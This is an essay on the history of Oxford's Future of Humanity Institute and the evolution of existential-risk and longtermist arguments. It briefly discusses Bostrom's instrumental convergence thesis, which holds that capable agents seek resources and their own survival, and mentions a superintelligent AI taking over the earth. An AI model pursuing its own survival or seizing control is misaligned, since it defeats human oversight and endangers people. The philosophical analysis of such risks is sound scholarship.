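The first grant paid for a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) puts Martin's support at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 percent of his gift. Sandberg wrote this history as the institute's final report, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition", but its mission statement did not mention extinction.

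Several of the institute's people came from the Extropian list. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was one of the first three researchers Bostrom hired. He arrived in January 2006, and both he and Bostrom rented rooms in Derek Parfit's house. Hanson became a research associate. In November 2006 the institute helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky published his essays about changing his mind on AI. The forum LessWrong later grew out of the blog. Drexler joined the institute in 2011 and stayed until it closed.

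Toby Ord, another early recruit, had instead started out worrying about poverty. Peter Singer had argued that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give up the price of a coat to save a child far away. Ord accepted this, pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and later helped found effective altruism. People like him eventually brought the institute most of its money.

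### Enhancement and catastrophe side by side

The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008. Bostrom's group worked on cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed. The centre and the institute shared offices.

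In 2006, Bostrom and Ord published one of the best-known arguments of this period, the "reversal test". Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, but hardly anybody thinks it would be good to lower it. Bostrom and Ord argued that the objectors must therefore believe human intelligence already happens to be at about the best possible level, which would be quite a coincidence. If the objectors could not explain it, Bostrom and Ord suspected them of a bias towards whatever already exists. People can pass the test, for example by showing that the change itself would be too risky or costly.

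The test also challenges the view that humanity could stay as it is forever without losing much. It is a good reply to someone who simply assumes that present human capacities are the best ones, but it shows at most that something better is probably possible. Bostrom's 2002 classification implies that missing it would be nearly as bad as extinction, which the test does not show.

Bostrom and Sandberg were more cautious in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009). They wanted supporters of an enhancement to explain why, if it was beneficial, evolution hadn't already produced it. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, a brain that used more energy would have endangered ancestors who often went hungry, but people with plenty of food can sustain one. If nobody can find an explanation, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback.

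In May 2007 the institute held a two-day workshop on mind uploading, which its staff called "whole brain emulation". Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap the following year, setting out what scanners, software and computers would have to achieve. They estimated that running one mind would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if modelling the signals between neurons was enough, 10²² if the model also needed the electrical activity inside each neuron, and 10²⁵ if it needed the chemistry as well. In 2003 Bostrom had assumed 10¹⁷, which gave him 10³⁸ minds at a time in the supercluster. The middle estimate reduces that to 10³³. This doesn't affect his case for putting safety before speed, since the number of minds changes the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion.

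Over the same years, the institute was also trying to make the study of catastrophes a recognised subject. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky was among the speakers, and Bostrom and Ćirković published an edited book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its chapters covered dangers including asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. The editors suggested that a disaster would count as a global catastrophe if it killed ten million people or did ten trillion dollars' worth of damage, so an expert on asteroids could write about such disasters without having any opinion on posthumans.

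Sandberg and Bostrom also asked people at the conference to estimate the risks. The median answer was a 19 percent chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, with 5 percent each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnological weapons and 1 percent for nuclear war. Respondents were already more worried about AI and nanotechnology, both of which the Extropians had wanted, than about nuclear war. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are not a random sample, so the survey is better evidence of what the new field believed than of how dangerous the century is.

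In 2009 Bostrom and Savulescu published *Human Enhancement*, a collection whose contributors included Michael Sandel, one of the best-known critics of enhancement. Sandberg writes that the institute regarded the present human condition as neither fixed nor "the only or best state of being", and hoped that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities". Staff studied enhancement to find out whether that future would be good, and catastrophe to find out what might prevent it.

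For the first few years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to work on whatever funders would pay for. By July 2007 they had produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, but Sandberg concedes that they may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants. The enhancement programme may therefore have been less important to them than its size suggests.

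### The turn to AI

By 2010 the work on enhancement was winding down. Sandberg says this was because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent, and because the academics who argued about enhancement had mostly settled into fixed positions. The last paper under "Human Enhancement" on the Future of Humanity Institute's list of its key papers dates from 2014.

Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk there, and people read an early draft of the book. Bostrom hired two researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, to work on technical ways of making AI safe.

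In a 2012 paper, Bostrom set out two claims on which much of the book depends. The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that capable agents with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with nearly any goal. The first claim contradicts what the young Yudkowsky had assumed when he wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

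*Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. In it, Bostrom still discussed enhancement and uploading, but largely as routes to superintelligence and as developments that might affect how safely it arrives. He and Carl Shulman had calculated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 or 12 points, if scientists learned to predict intelligence from genes well enough. Bostrom wanted to know how a smarter population would affect the risk from AI, since it might build a dangerous AI sooner but might also be better at controlling one.

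Bostrom also named two kinds of risk to weigh when deciding whether to wait. A "state risk", such as having no defence against asteroids, grows the longer humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A "step risk" comes from making a particular transition, and making the transition more slowly may reduce the risk. Bostrom thought a disaster was very unlikely within a decade if technology stayed as it was, so an extra decade of preparation would add little risk and might help a great deal. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, as he had in 2002, but he now saw a strong case for superintelligence arriving later rather than sooner.

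Some of the research was less speculative. In 2002 Bostrom had admitted that nobody knew how to allow properly for the fact that only survivors can look back on their past. In 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark found a way to do it for cosmic disasters that would destroy whole planets. If these were common, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before one struck. Earth formed rather late compared with other habitable planets, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

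Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used a simpler method in 2019 to estimate the danger from all natural causes. Humans have been around for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They checked the result against the record of other species, because we could be here to ask the question even if those species had died out. The calculation does not depend on transhumanism, and it supports Bostrom's old suspicion that most of the danger comes from people.

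After *Superintelligence*, the institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and a €2 million award from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received and about ten times what Martin had provided in the first six years. By 2019 about 40 people worked at the institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had opened at Cambridge in 2012, with the Oxford institute's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its first executive director.

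### How "posthumanity" became "technological maturity"

While the institute was turning to AI, Bostrom was also revising the concept of existential risk. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) still divided humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, but it defined posthumanity much more broadly than before. Any one of several changes would now be enough for a "posthuman condition". One was a life expectancy of more than 500 years. Another was a population of more than a trillion, even if they were ordinary people who aged and died at 80.

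In the same essay he proposed the "technological completion conjecture", that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, today's funding choices affect only how soon each one arrives. Bostrom said the conjecture could be false, because some technologies might be too difficult even with unlimited time, or nobody might ever bother to develop them. He also noted that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

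In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom called the end of this process "technological maturity". He defined it as having capabilities that allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He then rebuilt his classification around it.

| | 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential | A bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life *prematurely*, or drastically and forever reduce its chances of developing in *desirable* ways |
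| No survivors | **Bang:** a fairly sudden disaster drives intelligent life extinct | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Development stops | **Crunch:** human life continues but can never become posthuman | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| A bad arrival | **Shriek:** the posthumanity achieved is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
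| A later loss | **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what we value | **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them |

The 2002 and 2013 classes do not match exactly. A bang could happen at any time, but human extinction in the 2013 sense has to come before maturity, so a mature civilisation that blew itself up would count as subsequent ruination. A civilisation that seemed excellent at first but was bound to decay counted as a whimper in 2002 and as a kind of flawed realisation in 2013.

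Replacing "posthuman" with "technologically mature" made one real change, shifting the focus from what people are to what they can do. A society might learn to stop ageing and enhance minds, offer both to everyone, and find that everyone prefers to live and die as people do now. It would never become posthuman in the original sense, but it would be technologically mature if its other technology were equally advanced. Under the 2013 definition, it would have suffered an existential disaster only if its way of life were far worse than the alternatives it turned down. A critic of enhancement can accept that definition and argue that this society has done very well.

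In another way, the new standard is more demanding. Suppose people live to 500 and think far better than anyone does today, but research then stops forever, well short of what is possible. These people would be posthuman by Bostrom's 2009 definition, but their situation would count as permanent stagnation under the 2013 standard.

The word "desirable" in the new definition also excludes the loss of potential not worth keeping, such as a civilisation's potential for cruelty, which the 2002 wording did not explicitly do. Bostrom did not specify which developments are desirable. He wrote that our present ideas about value may be badly confused, so we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Transhumanists and their critics can share that aim without first settling their argument about what the future is for.

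Much of the content stayed the same, however. Bostrom classed a peaceful world stuck forever at roughly today's technology as a "crunch" in 2002 and as "permanent stagnation" in 2013. He wrote that never reaching technological maturity would, on the face of it, be an enormous loss, which leaves room to argue otherwise. He thought the loss would be so large because a mature civilisation could settle space, enhance human biology and run minds on computers. *The Transhumanist FAQ* describes the same hopes. His estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of future life relied on running minds on computers. By "humanity" he still meant all Earth-originating intelligent life, including uploads.

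The new wording therefore allowed for other views of a good future while keeping the transhumanist one. Its main remaining commitment is that humanity must not lose the chance to develop nearly all the powers technology can give. The reversal test offers some support for this, since it would be surprising if the powers we happen to have now were the right ones to keep forever. But people who think some powers are too dangerous for anyone to hold would disagree, and they might see a permanent halt as the best outcome available.

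Bostrom had published the 2002 paper in the transhumanists' journal, but the 2013 paper appeared in *Global Policy*, whose readers had no particular reason to share transhumanist goals. The institute's public language also moved away from transhumanism. By 2017 its mission was to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future", and it no longer promised to study how technology may change human beings. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the institute's next widely read book, defined existential risk without referring to posthumanity or technological maturity.

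### The closure

In 2019 some staff brainstormed existential risks to the institute. Many of them suggested trouble with the university's administration, and some mentioned a hiring freeze. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze both hiring and fundraising. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was still unspent, and researchers began to leave. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, became an independent organisation in 2021.

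Staff mostly blamed bureaucracy. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a forecasting project early in the Covid pandemic, told Ough that a donor had offered to pay for a worldwide version, but that the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because he needed to hire outside software engineers. In a statement also quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" followed by "death by bureaucracy". He noted that most of his researchers were no longer philosophers but still answered to a philosophy faculty.

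Some of them also blamed themselves. Sandberg admits that they neglected university politics and sometimes misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take their messages. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Staff also once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and by their own account the request was badly received.

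In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. In August the university concluded that he was not a racist, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

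Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. In a comment that readers shared in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. It told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. According to Bostrom, officials said privately that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and they denied that the email played any part.

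Almost all the detail therefore comes from one side, though the staff also criticise themselves, which makes their account more believable. They do not suggest that Oxford objected to the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, where more conventional philosophers worked on the long-term future, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when Bostrom's institute closed. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference seems more likely to have caused the conflict than transhumanism or existential risk.

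By then the work no longer depended on one institute. The former governance team, renamed the Centre for the Governance of AI, was one of the leading organisations in its field, and dozens of former staff worked for AI companies, think tanks and governments. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at the institute, had helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' answers. Ord joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Drexler continued to work on AI strategy. Sandberg, who was writing a very long book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve, moved to the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.

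Bostrom left Oxford and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. A few weeks before the closure, he had published *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which he asks what people would do with their lives if humanity had avoided every disaster and reached technological maturity.

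## 2009–2026: can the argument stand without transhumanism?

Bostrom took most of the numbers in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" from people who hoped to become posthuman. Over the next two decades, other philosophers, many of them at Oxford, rewrote the argument for readers who did not share that hope. Readers can test how much each version depends on transhumanism by removing space settlement, digital minds and radical enhancement and seeing how much of the conclusion remains.

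In 2013, Bostrom offered a version of the argument without transhumanist assumptions, in the *Global Policy* paper that replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity". If a billion people live on earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

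Bostrom also gave a much larger figure of 10⁵⁴ years of life for minds running on computers, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. He supposed this figure had only a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would save 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom wrote that this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰.

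The figure of 10⁵⁴ looks like a mistake. Bostrom equated it with 10⁷¹ computing operations. At the 10¹⁷ operations a second he had assumed for a mind in 2003, those would produce 10⁵⁴ *seconds* of thought, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years. With the smaller number, the same tiny reduction in risk still saves about 3 × 10²² lives, more than Bostrom claimed. Reducing the figure by a factor of about 30 million doesn't change the conclusion, so the argument is either very robust or has something wrong with it.

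### Very small chances of very large futures

Bostrom had already parodied such reasoning in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). In the paper, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back and give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which he says he can supply by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. That makes his expected gain about 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

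Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. An appeal for donations to lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is as suspect as the offer from Pascal's mugger, because nobody could tell whether a donation had lowered the risk by that much or raised it.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024) that fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject outright. Suppose you are certain of one more good year of life, and someone offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten. The swap seems worth taking. Each further swap multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 10,000 swaps, you have about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die at once. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse an enormous gain at some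 point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Both options are uncomfortable, but many people would still choose one of them over paying the mugger.

Another response is to put an upper limit on value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Their intuition is that we shouldn't give up this future for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction, no matter how good the better one would be. If value levels off near this utopia, one-in-a-trillion chances can't dominate our decisions, however many people might live across the galaxies.

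But suffering doesn't seem to level off. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if happiness has a low ceiling and suffering has none, even a one in 10²² chance that someone fills them all with misery would make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who adopted the ceiling to escape fanaticism would therefore become obsessed with tiny chances of hell instead.

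The simplest reply is to avoid relying on tiny probabilities, which may be possible for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high and that people can substantially reduce it.

### Extinction is not the only thing that lasts

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the far future matters most but doubted that this made preventing extinction the priority. He distinguished the immediate benefits of a good deed from two longer-lasting effects. Saving a child's life, for example, might slightly speed up a country's development, and it might also change the world's "trajectory", the course that history takes afterwards. Bostrom had shown that safety is worth more than speed, but he had not compared safety with other lasting changes to the trajectory.

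Such changes can depend on chance. A different group of men would have written a different United States Constitution, and it is now very hard to amend. By contrast, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have, so he mostly made it arrive sooner. If social norms or political systems can become entrenched as the Constitution has, but for much longer, a small improvement to them might be worth a great deal. Beckstead conceded that preventing extinction is far better than making the future a millionth better. But he pointed out that we can't judge where an extra hour or dollar will do the most good from the size of a problem alone.

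Bostrom joked in an email reply that one can keep weakening a principle until it becomes "do what is best", at which point the analytic philosopher may rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". More substantively, he answered that getting stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that many civilisations that start out good enough might gradually approach the best possible course anyway. He agreed that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures instead range smoothly from bad to good.

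Beckstead's version still begins with the premise that humanity's expected future is astronomically large. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* reports Beckstead's rough estimate of its length. He gives humanity a 1 percent chance of lasting another billion years and, if it does, a further 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. The first possibility contributes about 10 million expected years and the second 10 billion, so 99.9 percent of the expected duration comes from leaving earth. Without space, the expected future is still about 10 million years, the same period that Sagan had assumed.

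Beckstead's later restatement, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014), relies on the principle that good work of any kind matters more when it affects more people. *If* humanity survives, then, shaping its future matters roughly in proportion to the number of people who will live in it. This argument can appeal to readers who deny that it is good to create happy people, since they can still want future people to have good lives, but it gives them no new reason to make sure that those people exist.

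### A definition for people who disagree about the future

Cotton-Barratt and Ord examined the definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagined a totalitarian regime that conquers the world and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion. After thousands of years, a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though humanity lost nearly everything when the regime took over. Bostrom's 2013 definition correctly classifies the takeover as the catastrophe, because it permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

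But people might have a slight chance of escaping the regime. If they do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it is hard to call the regime an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed instead defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

In a made-up example, a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the regime is worth nothing. If the regime's takeover cuts the chance of a free future from 80 percent to 5 percent, the expected value falls from 80 units to 5. The takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape by luck. Such an escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

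Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. In 2002 Bostrom would have called it an existential disaster if a happy world permanently banned enhancement and uploading. Under the new definition, a transhumanist who had expected nine-tenths of the future's value to come from posthuman lives would agree with him, but someone who had expected none of it to come from such lives would see no catastrophe. Because the definition leaves open what is valuable, two people can agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about which risks are existential.

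Some philosophers doubt that the new definition changes much. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential is equivalent to defining it as a loss of expected value. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp, who are critics of the field's founders, describe the expected-value definitions as more abstract than Bostrom's "techno-utopian" ones but very similar to them.

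*The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book for a general audience, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Only some of Ord's reasons for preventing one concern the size of the future, and the others don't require anyone to become posthuman. He argued that the people alive today would die or suffer, and that we would be abandoning projects earlier generations handed down to us. He also argued that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival is imprudent, as a person would be, and that we may be the only beings anywhere who can understand the universe.

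Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If the risk is that high, the argument for reducing it doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities, or even on the value of future generations. About 7.8 billion people were alive in 2020, so a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that they would all be killed would save 78 million lives in expectation.

Transhumanism returns near the end of the book, where Ord asks what our potential consists of. He thinks that fulfilling it would probably turn us into something beyond present humanity, and that staying as we are forever might waste most of it. He has already argued for safety on other grounds, so a reader can reject this chapter and still accept the rest of the argument.

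### What a hundred dollars can do

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the bolder claim that the best options in our most important decisions are those that do the most for the far future. They count "Astronomical Waste" as a forerunner and try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker premises. They also cite it for the point that digital minds could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently than biological ones.

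Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with one of the best ways to help people now. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They estimate what $100 does for the future under three assumptions about the future's expected size.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main one is 10²⁴, which they consider very low, because even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. The second is 10¹⁸, based on a one-in-a-billion chance that such humans settle the solar system. The third is 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years on earth and no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

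| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴ lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Earth only (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there is any realistic chance of settling space, all three projects beat bednets by a huge margin. On the earth-only estimate, the asteroid search does far worse than bednets, pandemic prevention does slightly worse, and AI safety does 4,000 times better. NASA's original asteroid survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, did twice as well as bednets even on that estimate, because it was looking for the asteroids that were easiest to find.

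The earth-only figure also depends on how long people expect humanity to last. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the same 10¹⁴ comes from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for the billion years that earth stays habitable. Someone who put that chance at 10 percent would expect 10¹⁶ lives, and pandemic prevention would then save almost two lives per $100, some 70 times as many as bednets. So the case for the far future can still be made without space or digital minds, but it becomes an ordinary comparison between good causes, and the result depends on estimates like these.

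The AI figure is the weakest in the table. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard evidence supports the second number. A sceptic who put both at 0.001 percent would get only 0.001 lives saved per $100, fewer than bednets save. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable, and surveys of AI researchers support them on the first number. The second was a guess about a very small field in 2021, and they were unsure whether their conclusion would still hold if the world spent much more on such work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney take up that question and argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which falls well short of the sweeping changes that some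 longtermists want.

AI also lets Greaves and MacAskill appeal to people who don't think extinction is bad in itself. A dictator with a lead in AI could conquer the world, crush all opposition with AI police, and leave an AI successor in charge forever. The population would be large with or without such a dictatorship, so preventing it could improve the lives of people who will exist either way. That makes the argument less dependent on total utilitarianism. But much of that population might be AIs, so anyone who doubts that software can be conscious will see less at stake.

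Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may need their assumption about small probabilities. By their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is well within the range that people insure against. A $100 donation lowers it by one in a trillion, which resembles the mugger's offer. But it would be odd to call each donation foolish if the ten million donations that make up the $1 billion are sensible together.

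### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad granted the total utilitarian all of their moral assumptions, including expected value, but disputed the premise that we should expect a long future. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model that Ord had used. In this model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, and we can affect the risk only in our own century.

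With *r* at 20 percent, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, a 64 percent chance of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is

0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + 0.512*v* + … = 4*v*.

Now suppose that we remove this century's risk completely. Humanity is certain to get through it, but the 20 percent risk returns in the next century and stays. The expected value is now

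*v* + 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + … = 5*v*.

We have gained one century's worth of value. With a risk of 1 percent in every century, the future is worth 99*v* before we remove this century's risk and 100*v* after, so the gain is again *v*. In general, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* before and *v*/*r* after, and the difference is always *v*. A higher risk gives us more to prevent but shortens the future we save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

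An extra century for billions of people is still an enormous benefit, but not an astronomical one. A project that lowers the risk by one in a trillion gains only a trillionth of that benefit. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

Future centuries might be better or more populous than ours. If people spread from Earth in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and value might grow with it. On that assumption, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 60*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If the risk is 0.2 percent per century, the same proportional cut is worth 75 million *v*. Space settlement can therefore greatly increase the value of reducing risk, but the increase is far larger if the risk is low. This is awkward for people like Ord who believe that the risk is high and that reducing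 it has astronomical value.

They have a good reply, which is that the risk may be high now but won't stay high. Sagan called our era a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and afterwards the risk drops to a lower level *s*. The gain from removing this century's risk is now

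*v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term can never exceed *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With *r* at 20 percent, this gives:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16*v* | 4*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.1% | 160*v* | 28*v* | 1*v* |
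| 0.01% | 1,600*v* | 269*v* | 1*v* |

If the period of peril is short and we are very safe afterwards, preventing extinction now is worth thousands of centuries or more. But if the period lasts 50 centuries, we will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, whatever we do today.

Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds to expect such a drop. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds their account short on details. He estimates that even a perfectly united world would care at most about twenty times as much about existential risk as a large country does now. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so they should eventually spend enough to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and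 that protective technology can be dangerous too, since people who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it.

He also does not think that space colonies would help soon enough. They would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. A superintelligent AI that had taken over the earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many centuries away.

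Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting a single careful authority in charge of the world. Bostrom proposed something similar, a "singleton", in 2002. This may be the most plausible way for the risk to fall quickly and stay low, and it relies on a technology transhumanists were counting on.

Defenders of the astronomical argument don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century. That possibility alone makes removing this century's risk worth about 160,000*v*. Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who think such safety is so unlikely that they would again be relying on tiny probabilities. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to more complicated patterns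 of risk and growth to find out when reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

Thorstad also allows that some precautions may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. High risk strengthens that argument, because more of us are likely to die without the precautions, but it weakens the argument from future generations. Ord's one-in-six estimate therefore best supports the case for precautions among readers who have no interest in the far future.

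### Surviving and flourishing

In August 2025 the research group Forethought began publishing *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They split the value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it.

MacAskill thinks there is more to gain from Flourishing than from survival. Suppose, in line with his rough views, that we have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that futures in which we survive would average only 10 percent of the value they could have. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 percent, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent. The second gain is 36 times as large as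 the first, though it may be much harder to achieve.

The 10 percent figure depends on a pessimistic view of prosperity. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, and that only a narrow range of possible futures would be near-best. People in the past thought their societies were decent while they kept slaves, and a rich civilisation might make a similar mistake about digital minds.

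In January 2026 MacAskill and Assadi used this to argue directly against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an okay outcome. They imagine that small groups of terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered germs. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make the future permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5 percent less valuable. If surviving without the government is worth 100 units, the expected value is 0.99 × 100, or 99 units, without it and 95 with it. Under maxipok the government is still the better choice, because the rule considers only the probability of disaster.

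The example works only if a 5 percent loss can last. The best defence of maxipok, from Bostrom's 2013 email, is that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could aim for almost anything, and might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them. Different groups might also divide up the stars. If one group used its share superbly and the others wasted theirs, the value of the future would depend on the size of that share, and could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible.

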